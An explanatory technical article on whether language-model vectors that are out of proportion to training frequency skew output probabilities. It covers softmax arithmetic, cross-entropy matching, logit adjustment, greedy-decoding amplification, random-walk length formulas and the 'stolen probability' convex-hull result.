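# Concept vectors out of proportion to training frequency, and skewed model outputs

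## Background: how vectors become output probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far, and writes by repeatedly using those probabilities to choose the next piece. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions fit a large collection of text, called the corpus. Some of these numbers form vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, and each word in the model's vocabulary has at least one. Researchers have also found vectors for broader concepts, such as a topic, a sentiment or a gender. Some words and concepts occur far more often in the corpus than others. A model might represent some of them more strongly or more weakly than their frequency warrants, and it might then write them too often or too seldom. Both claims need evidence, and stating them precisely takes a little arithmetic.

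### Tokens, logits and the softmax

A model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. It works in a series of layers, and at each layer it has a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. Every token has an output vector (also called an unembedding or output embedding). To predict the next token, the model multiplies each output vector by the last hidden state, number by number, and adds up the products. The sum is the token's logit, or raw score. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total.

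Take a vocabulary of three words, and suppose that after "the cat sat on the" the hidden state is (2, 1).

| Token | Output vector | Logit | e to the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | (1, 1) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 20.09 | 70.5% |
| sofa | (1, 0) | 2 + 0 = 2 | 7.39 | 25.9% |
| moon | (−0.5, 1) | −1 + 1 = 0 | 1.00 | 3.5% |

Doubling the length of the vector for "sofa" raises its logit from 2 to 4 and its probability from 25.9% to 72.1%. Doubling the vector for "moon" has no effect here because its logit is zero. After a different text, with hidden state (2, 0), doubling it would lower the logit from −1 to −2 and make "moon" less likely. A longer output vector magnifies whatever logit the context gives the word, positive or negative, so it doesn't always make the word more likely.

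A change to the logit itself has a simpler effect. The odds of a token are p/(1−p), its probability divided by that of all other tokens combined. Under the softmax, this equals e^(logit) for the token divided by the sum of e^(logit) over all the other tokens, so adding d to that one logit multiplies the token's odds by e^d. With d = 2, the multiplier is about 7.39. A token at 1% goes from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 7.39 to 99, which is a probability of about 6.9%. Adding 2 also takes a token from 50% to 88%, and one from 99% to only 99.9%. The logarithm of the odds, called the log odds, starts at −4.6, 0 and 4.6 for these three tokens and rises by 2 for each.

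Some models also add to each logit a fixed number that does not depend on the text. Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* that this makes the prediction a product of two parts, one that depends on context and one that does not. The fixed part would naturally represent how common each word is. In their translation models, it hardly changed from its starting value during training, so the information about word frequency must have been elsewhere in the parameters. It could be in a frequency direction, which is a direction in the output space along which common tokens score high and rare tokens score low. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) explains that part of every logit in GPT-2 comes from multiplying the token's output vector with one vector that is the same for every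 prompt.

GPT-2 and Gemma use the same set of vectors to read tokens and to score them, while Llama 3 and the larger Qwen3 models use separate sets. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, trained OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model with shared vectors, and found that about 70% of the training signal reaching those vectors in the first thousand steps came from the scoring side. Shared vectors therefore mostly resemble output vectors, but editing one also changes how the model reads the word.

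### Frequency in the corpus and frequency after a prompt

Judging whether a model produces a token or concept too often requires a frequency to compare against. Corpus frequency is the share of the training text that the token or concept makes up across all contexts. Reference frequency is the frequency that the training data imply for the kind of prompt being tested. "Aires" makes up a minute share of English text, but "Buenos" is almost always followed by it, so a model that gives it 98% probability there is not overusing it. A model that gave "the" 5% probability after "Buenos" would be badly wrong, even though "the" makes up about one word in twenty of English text.

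Models do go through a phase of roughly this mistake. Meister and colleagues found that early in training their models' predictions came close to plain corpus frequencies for every context, and only later did they learn what context adds. So skew in a trained model means a departure from the reference frequency. (Which training passages count as the same kind of prompt is a choice researchers have to make, and not an easy one.)

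Amplification means that the output frequency is further from even than the reference frequency, in the same direction. Suppose "she" follows a certain set of prompts about nurses 80% of the time in the training text and "he" 20%. A model that writes "she" 90% of the time amplifies the skew, while one that writes it 70% of the time is still skewed, but less than its data. The decoding method alone can also cause amplification. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of sampling in proportion to probability, so it turns 80% into 100% even when nothing is wrong with the vectors.

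KL divergence is the usual measure of how much two whole distributions differ. It is the sum, over all tokens, of the token's probability in the data times the natural logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the model's. Equal distributions give zero. If the data split two words 50/50 and the model splits them 90/10, the result is 0.51. Swapping the roles of data and model gives 0.37, so the order matters. The token that went from 1% to 6.9% gives only 0.042, so a model can have a low KL divergence from its data even when it produces a rare word about seven times as often as in the data.

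### Vectors for concepts

A concept vector is a direction in the model's internal space whose strength tracks a concept. The simplest way to compute one is to take the average hidden state over texts that show the concept and subtract the average over texts that do not. For example, subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones would give a vector for harmfulness. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for most of its experiments. Steering means adding a multiple of such a vector to the hidden state while the model generates.

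A concept vector is an estimate made from chosen examples at a chosen layer, and it need not match any token, whereas the output vector for a word such as "sofa" is a row in a table inside the model and can be looked up. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic researchers Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It responds to the bridge's name, descriptions of it and pictures of it, although the researchers had used only text to search for directions.

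The same label can also refer to different vectors. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) give the example of gender in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. One group defined it by pairs such as "king" and "queen", and another by sentences about nurses. They conclude that a claim about a concept vector has a definite meaning only if it specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the concept and the set of test texts.

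If the vector is added at the last layer, its effect on the probabilities follows directly from the softmax. Adding (0, 1) to the hidden state in the example above raises the logits of "mat" and "moon" by 1 each and doesn't change the logit of "sofa". The probability of "moon" rises from 3.5% to 4.2%. It would have risen to 9% if only the logit of "moon" had increased. A concept vector changes the logits of many tokens at once, so the change in any one token's probability depends on the changes to the other logits. Lee and colleagues note that most experiments find the clearest concept directions at earlier layers. The rest of the model transforms a change made there before it reaches the logits, so the effect on the logits is no longer a simple sum.

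### Measuring how strongly a model represents something

No agreed measure of this exists. The most obvious candidate, the concept vector's length, can't be used. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states that the vector's direction encodes the attribute but not its strength, since any positive multiple of the vector has the same qualitative effect. Many researchers also rescale the vector to length one.

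The length of an output vector does not consistently rise or fall with token frequency. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work in which frequent tokens had much shorter vectors than rare ones. In GPT-2, tokens that the model is less likely to generate also tend to have longer output vectors. But in OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps, Lopardo and colleagues found that length increased with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and decreased only beyond that. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (2022) reports that in RoBERTa and Llama 2, the squared distance between a vector and a baseline vector rose roughly in line with the KL divergence between the word distributions they imply. If that is right, a long vector marks an informative word, and frequency may be the wrong standard for judging its length.

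A second candidate is how well a linear readout, a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, recovers the concept. Low scores can mislead. Lee and colleagues describe readouts from a model trained on the board game Othello that identified stones as black or white only 62–75% of the time, but reached 99% when the labels were "my" stones and "your" stones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example, in which a single number stores two rare yes/no features as the first minus the second. A readout that treats positive and negative values separately errs only when both features are present, so it recovers both almost perfectly when they are rare enough. The best linear readout explains half the variance of each, however rare they are.

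A model may make little use of what a high-scoring readout finds. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, built vectors for categories such as "mammal" and tested whether they identified the right category for an item, and whether swapping one category's vector for another's made the model prefer the new category. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the vectors scored 0.80 on the first test and 0.12 on the second. The scores also depended strongly on how the vectors were built. In Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over five subject areas, a simple average of hidden states scored 0.40 and 0.16 on the two tests, while the group's own method scored 0.75 and 0.56 on the same concepts.

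Researchers can also measure how often, and how strongly, a concept's direction is active. Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a few active directions at a time, which they call features. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but they found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on its frequency. This is limited evidence about the model's own vectors, because they trained the autoencoder on text much like the model's training data, so the frequency effect could come from the autoencoder. The frequency a concept needed to have a feature also changed with the number of features they allowed the autoencoder.

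A feature's activity can also be a misleading guide to its importance. For a prompt in which John wants to be alone, ending with "John feels", the features with the greatest average activity included ones for the word "alone" and for the "be" in "want to be". Ablation, which means removing a component or fixing it at zero or its average to see what changes, instead identified a feature for wanting solitude and one for sadness as important. In a sharper case, Shi and colleagues swapped a component that held some 6 to 7% of the variance of concept vectors, and the new concept appeared among the model's top five outputs on 59% of trials. When they swapped the remainder, it did so on 5%.

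The experiment that bears most directly on frequency is by Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained small networks, not language models, to report several independent yes/no features of an input, some present in 50% of the examples and others in 10%. The networks learned all of them perfectly, but the rarer features accounted for less of the variation in the internal representation than common ones of equal difficulty. Some of that gap may be arithmetic, because a feature that shifts the representation by a fixed distance contributes variance in proportion to p(1−p), where p is the fraction of examples that have the feature. That is 0.09 at 10% and 0.25 at 50%. Hard features also accounted for far less of the variation than easy ones, yet the network's answers were more sensitive to changes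 along them, since a much smaller push was enough to flip the answer.

### The causal claim in three links

The suspicion that misproportioned vectors skew what models write is really a chain of claims, and each can fail separately.

There is good correlational evidence that frequency shapes the vector. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) finds that a model represents facts such as a country's capital linearly when the two names often occur together in the training data. Lee and colleagues consider it an open question whether co-occurrence causes this.

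Calling a vector out of proportion to training frequency presupposes a standard of proportion, and the softmax rules out the simplest one, in which a vector's length scales directly with frequency. For one word to be a thousand times as probable as another in the same context, its logit must be higher by the natural logarithm of a thousand, about 6.9, which does not require a vector a thousand times as long. A vector can therefore look far out of proportion to frequency and still yield exactly the right probabilities.

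*The departure skews the outputs.* Evidence for this claim would be a model whose outputs depart from the reference frequency, and in which correcting the vector, with the data and the way of choosing tokens held fixed, brings them back. A weak representation is not enough evidence, since Lampinen and colleagues' networks represented rare features weakly and still reported them without error. Showing that changing a vector changes the output is not enough either, because adding 2 to a logit will change the output in any model, whether or not the original vector was at fault.

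## When training should make output frequencies match the corpus

Before attributing a skewed output to a vector, one needs to know what output frequencies a model without faults would produce. Training constrains these frequencies fairly tightly. A language model learns by minimising cross-entropy loss. At each position in the corpus, it assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of that probability, and training reduces the average loss over all positions. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 50%, 4.6 for 1%, and zero for 100%.

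In the earlier example, "she" follows the prompts about nurses 80% of the time and "he" 20%. A model that gives "she" probability p after all of these prompts has an average loss of −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p). The loss is 0.500 at p = 0.8, 0.545 at 0.9 and 0.526 at 0.7, so exaggerating the skew by ten points raises the loss more than understating it by ten. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) proves in general that only the true probabilities minimize the average loss. The loss in a context equals a fixed amount, which depends only on the data, plus the KL divergence of the model from the data, which is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The proof assumes that the model can represent the true probabilities and that training finds the best solution overall.

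Neither assumption is safe for a real language model, and most contexts longer than a few words occur only once in the corpus anyway. A weaker result holds under much less restrictive assumptions.

### A bias for each token

Suppose the model has a bias for every token, a number b that it adds to the token's logit whatever the text, and that training can adjust b freely. At a single position, the loss is the logarithm of the sum of e^(logit) over all tokens, minus the logit of the token that comes next. Raising b slightly raises the first term at a rate equal to the probability the model gives the token there. It raises the second at a rate of 1 if this token does come next and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging over the corpus gives

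slope of the loss in b = average predicted probability of the token − its corpus frequency.

When the loss is at its minimum, its slope with respect to a token's bias is zero, so the model's average probability for the token equals the token's frequency in the corpus. If a token makes up 1% of the corpus and the model gives it 1.3% on average, the slope is 0.003 and a lower bias would reduce the loss. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) states the underlying rule for two classes, which is that the slope for any weight is the average of the prediction error times the feature that the weight multiplies. A bias is the weight on a feature that always equals 1, so its slope is the average prediction error.

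The result holds however bad the rest of the model is. This is also its weakness, because a model can match the corpus frequency without matching the reference frequency. Suppose that "she" follows prompts about nurses 80% of the time and an equal number of prompts about engineers 20% of the time. A model that predicts 90% for nurses and 10% for engineers has the right average, 50%, but amplifies the skew in both groups.

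The output vectors close part of this gap. By the same rule, if a token's prediction error is multiplied by any one number in the final hidden state, the product must average to zero at the minimum. *Score Broadcast and Decorrelation* (2026) proves that errors and features are uncorrelated in this way at the optimum of cross-entropy. Suppose some weighted sum of the hidden state equals 1 for prompts about nurses and 0 for everything else. Then the errors must average to zero over the nurse prompts alone, so the model matches the reference frequency of every token on those prompts.

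It makes no difference to this argument whether the concept is strong or faint in the hidden state, because a larger weight makes up for a weaker signal. A faint concept does give a smaller slope, so training takes longer to reach the match. (In models that use one set of vectors for reading and scoring, the minimum balances both roles, and the match is only approximate.)

Something similar holds for properties of whole texts. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) take any numerical property of a text, such as how often it mentions the weather, and multiply the model's probability for each text by e^(α × property). At the α that gives the lowest loss, the property has the same average under the reweighted model as in the data. If the averages differed beforehand, as they would for a trained model that mentions the weather too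 often, the reweighting also lowers the loss.

Whether training finds such improvements depends on how easy they are to learn. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) assume that it finds the easy ones, and test whether a model's confidence therefore matches its accuracy. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, lowering the probability of its most common answer on those questions would reduce the loss. Across four sets of questions, confidence was close to accuracy for nearly all the models that were trained only to predict text and answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters. This is good evidence that the match extends from tokens to meanings, though only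 for questions with a right answer.

### A single short vector instead

GPT-2 has no bias for each token, only the vector mentioned earlier, c, which is the same for every prompt. A token's logit is the dot product of its output vector with (hidden state + c). The gradient of the loss with respect to c is the average output vector of the model's predictions, weighted by their probabilities, minus the average output vector of the tokens in the corpus. Optimizing c therefore guarantees only that these two averages are equal at the minimum, not that each token's predicted frequency matches its frequency in the corpus.

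The smallest GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and hidden states of 768 numbers. Equal averages therefore impose only 768 conditions on 50,257 token frequencies, so the frequencies of individual tokens can still differ from the corpus in many ways.

A three-token example shows how far output frequencies can be from corpus frequencies. Let the output vectors be single numbers, 1 for "mat", 0 for "sofa" and −1 for "moon", and let the corpus frequencies be 55%, 10% and 35%. The average output vector in the corpus is 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.20. If the hidden state carries no information about the text, the best c gives probabilities of 44%, 32% and 24%. The average is again 0.20, but "sofa" comes out about three times as often as in the corpus, because its logit always lies between the other two. A free bias for each token would have let the model match all three frequencies.

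In a real model, training also adjusts the output vectors. If some weighted sum of the hidden state is the same for every text, it works as a feature that always equals 1, and output frequencies again match the corpus token by token. Otherwise, how closely they can match depends on the hidden state.

### Setting the frequency term by hand

Before training their translation models, Meister and colleagues set each token's bias to the logarithm of its corpus frequency. If the rest of the model contributes equal logits, the softmax then outputs exactly the corpus frequencies. A model otherwise needs hundreds or thousands of updates to learn them. On five of six datasets, the translations were as good as or better than those of models whose bias started at zero or that had no bias.

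They also examined where the models stored token frequency after training. On one German-to-English dataset, the models gave the correct token a higher probability, on average, when it was common. Removing the bias left this trend in place in a model whose bias had started at zero, but appeared to reverse it in the model whose bias had started at the log frequencies.

*Grounded Compositional Outputs for Adaptive Language Modeling* (Pappas, Mulcaire and Smith, 2020) describes the bias in conventional language models as roughly the log frequency of each word. In Meister and colleagues' models, a bias that started at zero hardly changed during training, so it did not come to match log frequency. The derivation above is compatible with both findings because it determines the average prediction at the minimum, but not which parameters produce it.

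Logit adjustment uses the same term in the opposite direction, to remove the effect of class frequency. A classifier trained on a thousand pictures of one species and ten of another tends to guess the first when unsure, which is a problem if the rare species matters just as much. In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) subtract the logarithm of each class's training frequency from its logit after training, or build the offset into the loss, which is equivalent in principle. They show that this correction is the best possible for minimising the balanced error, which is the error rate averaged over classes regardless of their size. On a ten-class image dataset whose most common class had 100 times as many examples as its rarest, subtracting the logarithms after training reduced the balanced error from 27.2% to 22.6%. Multiplying the subtracted amount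 by a tuned factor reduced it to 19.1%.

A newer remedy than the classic logit adjustment divides each class's logit by the length of its vector, on the theory that common classes have longer vectors. This fails when a rare class has a negative logit and another class has a positive one, because no division by length can then put the rare class first. The theory is also doubtful. Menon and colleagues trained networks with two standard optimisation methods, momentum and Adam. Vector length rose with class frequency under momentum, but fell with frequency or was unrelated to it under Adam. The balanced errors were about the same. Networks with opposite relations between length and frequency can therefore do equally well on rare classes, which is a strong reason not to infer output skew from vector lengths.

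Logit adjustment needs the right frequencies to subtract. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) points out that it doesn't handle unknown or changing frequencies. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) replaces the class frequencies with the model's average predictions. The two would be the same if training had made the predictions match the frequencies exactly. Accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.7 points on two image collections, but most of the models came from methods designed to favour rare classes, so a mismatch was to be expected.

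### Where the match fails

Regularisation, meaning anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, moves the minimum of the training loss. With a penalty of (λ/2)b² on a token's bias b, the token's average predicted probability at the minimum equals its corpus frequency minus λb. Rare tokens have negative biases, so they end up above their corpus frequency. Label smoothing, which Meister and colleagues used, trains the model towards a target that is 90% the actual next token and 10% an even spread over the vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens, the even spread adds about 3 in a million to every token's target probability. A token with a frequency of one in a million then has an optimal average prediction of about four in a million, while one at 5% drops to 4.5%. Both effects flatten the distribution, which is the opposite of amplification. Weight decay, a penalty on the weights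 in general, also acts on the vectors, and its effect on rare tokens has to be determined by experiment.

Stopping training early tends to hurt rare tokens more than common ones. If a model ignores context and overpredicts one token by 30%, correcting the error lowers the average loss by about 0.0004 when the token's frequency is 1%, and by ten thousand times less when it is one in a million. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on the extra training a model needs to get from a solution that captures only the majority's traits to one that fits everyone. They illustrate the result on tabular and image data. Language models plausibly behave the same way with rare contexts, but that is an extrapolation.

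A model can also have too few dimensions, as in the example with "sofa". *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (2019) concludes that, in general, one short hidden vector can't represent every distribution over a large vocabulary. According to *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023), the output vectors show which tokens may have wrong probabilities for this reason.

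*LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) analyses recommendation systems built on transformers, the architecture that language models also use. It concludes that attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs earlier items, can turn small differences in items' popularity into disproportionate differences in exposure. A model flexible enough to reach the minimum of the loss would not distort its average probabilities on its own training data in this way, so the result must depend on limits to what the model can fit, or on how the system uses the model's predictions.

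Even a perfect match holds only over the training text. If the mix of prompts changes, the derivation no longer applies unless the model is also right within each kind of prompt. The mix changes in all ordinary use, because the model's own output becomes part of the text it continues. Braverman and colleagues bound how far the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 can drift in a generated text. For a model with a KL divergence of 0.01 per token, the bound reaches 1 after 50 tokens and so no longer limits the drift. They also found drift in practice. On human text, GPT-2 was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 24 equally likely words, and on its own text the figure rose to 61.

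*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) found the same growth in uncertainty in newer models with up to about 70 billion parameters. The paper estimates that, for ordinary prose, making a model ten times larger reduces the excess uncertainty by only about 11%. The text drifts towards more variety, which would tend to make unusual words too common. The paper attributes this drift to the model occasionally producing a token that was rare in its training data and then continuing badly from it.

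After training a model to predict text, developers usually train it on examples of good answers and then on people's preferences or other rewards. The first of these stages normally uses cross-entropy again, so the derivation still holds, but with the example answers as the corpus. It doesn't hold for the second stage, which trains the model to increase reward rather than to predict text. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The original and the one trained on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but the one also trained on preferences was much worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after. Most deployed chat models have been trained on preferences or other rewards, so their corpus is a poor guide to how often they should use a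 word.

### Greedy decoding and unavoidable amplification

Even when a model's probabilities match the corpus, the way a system chooses tokens can amplify a skew. Many systems divide the logits by a temperature before the softmax, which raises the odds between any two tokens to the power of 1/temperature. If a word has an 80% probability and there is only one alternative, its probability rises to 88% at a temperature of 0.7 and 94% at 0.5. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, is the limit as the temperature approaches zero.

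How much greedy decoding amplifies a skew in the corpus depends on how well the context predicts the next word. If the model assigns "she" a 60% probability after every prompt, it writes "she" every time. If 60% of prompts make "she" certain and the others make "he" certain, it writes "she" 60% of the time, with no amplification.

Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, work out the cases in between for a classifier that always picks the more probable of two classes. The majority class has a share p of the data, its prior. Each example has features that follow a bell curve within each class, with the same spread in both classes and no correlation between features. D is the distance between the two class averages, measured in units of that spread. The classifier is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it knows all these facts and makes as few errors as possible. Write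 Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and let β = −log(p/(1−p))/D. Then amplification, the share of majority predictions minus the true share, is

1 − p − (1−p)·Φ(β + D/2) − p·Φ(β − D/2).

With p = 3/4 and D = 1/2, the formula gives 0.238, so the classifier predicts the majority class 98.8% of the time, 23.8 percentage points more than that class's true share of 75%.

The reason is easiest to see in log odds. Before looking at any features, the log odds of the majority class are log 3, or 1.10. The features add an amount that varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 around +0.125 for majority examples and −0.125 for minority ones. The classifier picks the minority class only if the total falls below zero. For a minority example the total averages 0.97, almost two standard deviations above zero, so the classifier recognises only 2.6% of them. Better features change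 this quickly, as the formula shows for the same prior of 75%:

| Distance between classes (D) | Minority examples recognised | Share of majority predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 98.8% | 75.1% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 89.0% | 77.7% |
| 2 | 67.4% | 78.6% | 87.3% |
| 3 | 87.2% | 75.9% | 94.5% |

Leino and colleagues call this amplification unavoidable because any change that removes it makes the classifier less accurate. The loss of accuracy can be large. At D = 1/2, picking classes at random in proportion to their probabilities would restore the 75% share exactly, but accuracy would drop to about 64%. Logit adjustment would lower the share of majority predictions to 55% and accuracy to 60%.

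The formula is also reasonably accurate when its assumptions don't hold. On a dataset about drug use with a prior of 78% and D = 0.86, it gives an amplification of about 16 points, and Leino and colleagues measured 12. On a diabetes dataset, it gives 9 points, and they measured 8.

Calling this kind of amplification unavoidable assumes that there is a right answer and that accuracy is the goal. Neither is true when a language model picks a name for a character in a story, and sampling removes the amplification there without reducing accuracy. The vectors don't cause the amplification in either case. If an experiment uses greedy decoding and finds a skew of 99% against 75% in the data, the result doesn't show that the vectors are misproportioned, because the simplest explanation is greedy decoding itself.

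### Avoidable amplification from weak features

When the two classes are equally common, the formula gives zero, but Leino and colleagues still found amplification in simulations of this case. They traced it to the classifier's weights. Each class had one strong feature that indicated it, while many weak features all indicated class 1. The weak features had the same difference between class averages as the strong ones but much larger variance. The best classifier gives a feature with ten times the variance a tenth of the weight.

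They trained classifiers on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each example or small batch, and averaged the results over 100 runs. The classifiers gave the weak features too much weight. Because these features all favored class 1, the excess added up, and the classifiers predicted class 1 too often. The skew grew with the number of weak features and shrank with more data. It also disappeared when the features were extremely noisy, because training then reduced their weight. Other training methods on the same data produced less skew or hardly any, so gradient descent is at least part of the cause.

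This resembles the suspicion that misproportioned vectors skew what language models write, because in both cases a learned quantity is out of proportion to what the data warrant and skews the outputs. Here, though, the learned weight differed from the optimal weight, and the difference had nothing to do with how common a feature was.

For the repair, they measured each feature's average influence on the output and removed features in two ways. One removed the least influential features pointing to the majority class until both classes had equally many. The other kept only the features with the strongest influence in each direction, and searched for the cutoffs that gave the least skew without reducing accuracy on the training data. They applied both to simple classifiers and to the last layer of two image networks. The second method gave these results on test data:

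| Dataset | Majority prior | Amplification before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces labelled "attractive" or not (image network) | 50.4% | 7.7 points | 0.2 | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Birds and frogs (image network) | 50.0% | 1.8 | 0.4 | 93.0% | 94.0% |
| Prostate | 51.0% | 47.3 | 10.0 | 52.7% | 90.2% |
| Smokers | 51.9% | 47.4 | 8.0 | 50.0% | 59.0% |
| Colon | 64.5% | 23.1 | 22.6 | 58.5% | 58.7% |
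| Simulated weak features | 50.0% | 24.1 | 23.6 | 74.9% | 74.8% |

The search selected for low skew, so the drop in skew is less impressive than accuracy holding steady or improving. By Leino and colleagues' criterion, most of the skew in the first four rows was therefore avoidable.

The last row doesn't fit their explanation well. They built that dataset to have the problem the method is meant to fix, but the method barely helped. Removing features until the classes were even worked better, cutting the skew to 17.2 points and raising accuracy to 77.9%. They also compared their methods only with a standard penalty on the weights, not with simply shifting the classifier's bias. The prostate classifier predicted the majority class about 98% of the time on nearly balanced data, and a shift might have fixed much of that without changing any features.

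## How vector length, position and crowding can distort probabilities

A model can match its training data only if its vectors can express the right probabilities. Theorists have asked how a vector's length, its position among the other vectors, or the number of concepts sharing the same space could prevent this.

### The random-walk formula for length

The best-known formula linking vector length to word frequency comes from a theory of how text is produced, presented in *RAND-WALK* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2015). *RAND-WALK* represents the topic of a text as a point c on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. The topic drifts slowly, and the probability that a word comes next is proportional to e^(v·c), where v is the word's vector and v·c is its dot product with c. This is the softmax with the topic in place of the hidden state.

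They assume that the topic visits all parts of the sphere equally often and that word vectors have no preferred direction. With a large vocabulary, the sum of e^(v·c) over all words is then nearly the same number, Z, for almost every topic. A word's corpus frequency p(w) is therefore the average of e^(v·c) over all topics, divided by Z. When d is large, v·c follows something close to a bell curve with an average of zero and a variance of |v|²/d, where |v| is the vector's length. The average of e^x over such a curve is e^(variance/2), which gives, up to a small error,

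log p(w) = |v|²/(2d) − log Z.

If the first term is 5, lengthening the vector by 10% raises it to 5 × 1.1² = 6.05. The word should then be about 2.9 times as frequent (e^1.05).

A vector's length affects its word's probability even though every word's average logit is zero, because the softmax exponentiates logits. A word with a logit of +2 for half the topics and −2 for the other half has an average e^(logit) of 3.76, against 1 for a word whose logit is always zero. So in this theory, a word is common because it is extremely common in some topics. When the first term is 5, a topic that gives the word a logit of zero produces it only 1/148 as often as the corpus does overall. This describes "enzyme" fairly well but "the" poorly, since "the" is common in every topic.

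The formula fits moderately well for the vectors it was meant for, fixed word vectors computed from which words occur near each other. Zhou and Bollegala (2022), in *On the Curious Case of ℓ2 norm of Sense Embeddings*, tested it on vectors for separate meanings of words, trained with two standard methods on a corpus with hand-labelled meanings. The correlation between log frequency and squared length was 0.44 for both methods, so length accounted for about a fifth of the variation. Length predicted frequency much better among meanings of the same word. In a sample of ambiguous nouns, the meaning with the longest vector was the most frequent one 92% or 97% of the time, depending on the method, against 26% for random guessing. They found no such linear relation between log frequency and squared length for vectors from BERT, a transformer.

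The formula also doesn't predict the effect of lengthening an output vector in a transformer. It compares different words and assumes that every word's logit averages zero, whereas a transformer's frequency direction can keep a rare token's average logit well below zero. Suppose a token's logit follows a bell curve with average m and variance s². The average of e^(logit) is then e^(m + s²/2), and making the vector 10% longer multiplies m by 1.1 and s² by 1.21. Setting m = 0 and s² = 10 gives the example above. For a rare token with m = −8 and s² = 4, the exponent goes from −6 to −6.38, so the longer vector makes the token about a third rarer. Editing a token's average probability directly is more reliable, and *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) reports edits that raised or lowered it by a factor of up to 20.

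### Words inside the convex hull

The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, prove that if a word's output vector lies strictly inside the hull of the other words' vectors, some other word outscores it in every context. The proof assumes that logits have no bias, and it can be put in four steps:

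1. Call the word's vector p, and take any hidden state h other than zero. Because p is strictly inside the hull, moving it a tiny distance in the direction of h gives a point q that is still in the hull.
2. The dot product of q with h is greater than that of p with h, because the move was in the direction of h.
3. Since q is a weighted average of the other words' vectors, its dot product with h is the same weighted average of their logits.
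4. An average can't exceed the largest number in it. At least one other word therefore has a logit as high as q's, which is higher than p's.

Greedy decoding can never produce such a word. Sampling can, but the word's probability is always below 50% and often far lower. In the earlier example, "mat", "sofa" and "moon" had the vectors (1, 1), (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1). If a fourth word, "rug", has the average of these vectors, (0.5, 0.67), its logit is always the average of the other three logits. For a given average, the sum of e^(logit) over the three words is smallest when their logits are equal, so "rug" is most probable then, at 25%. A word at the plain average of a thousand others could get at most about 0.1%.

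Doubling the length of "rug" moves it to (1, 1.33), outside the triangle, where a hidden state of (0, 20) gives it a probability of over 99%. Short vectors are therefore more likely to be trapped. Demeter and colleagues expected rare words to be affected because they often had short vectors. In their example, the fairly rare word "America" should be almost certain after "the United States of".

They trained two kinds of language model on Wikipedia articles. AWD-LSTM comes from an older family than transformers, and the mixture of softmaxes (MoS) averages several softmax distributions for each prediction. An exact test of which words were inside the hull was too slow above ten dimensions, so they used an approximate test. For each word, they recorded the highest probability the model gave it anywhere in the training text. The table shows the average of these maximums for the 500 words with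 the highest values in each group. The last column is for a trigram model, which predicts from counts of three-word sequences and has no output vectors.

| Model | Dimensions | Words classed as interior | Interior words | Non-interior words | Trigram model, interior words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | 50 | 6,155 | 0.004% | 44.3% | 20.7% |
| AWD-LSTM | 100 | 5,205 | 0.018% | 89.2% | 15.6% |
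| AWD-LSTM | 200 | 2,064 | 0.113% | 99.0% | 12.5% |
| MoS | 50 | 4,631 | 0.4% | 76.5% | 16.8% |
| MoS | 100 | 4,371 | 8.6% | 92.9% | 22.6% |
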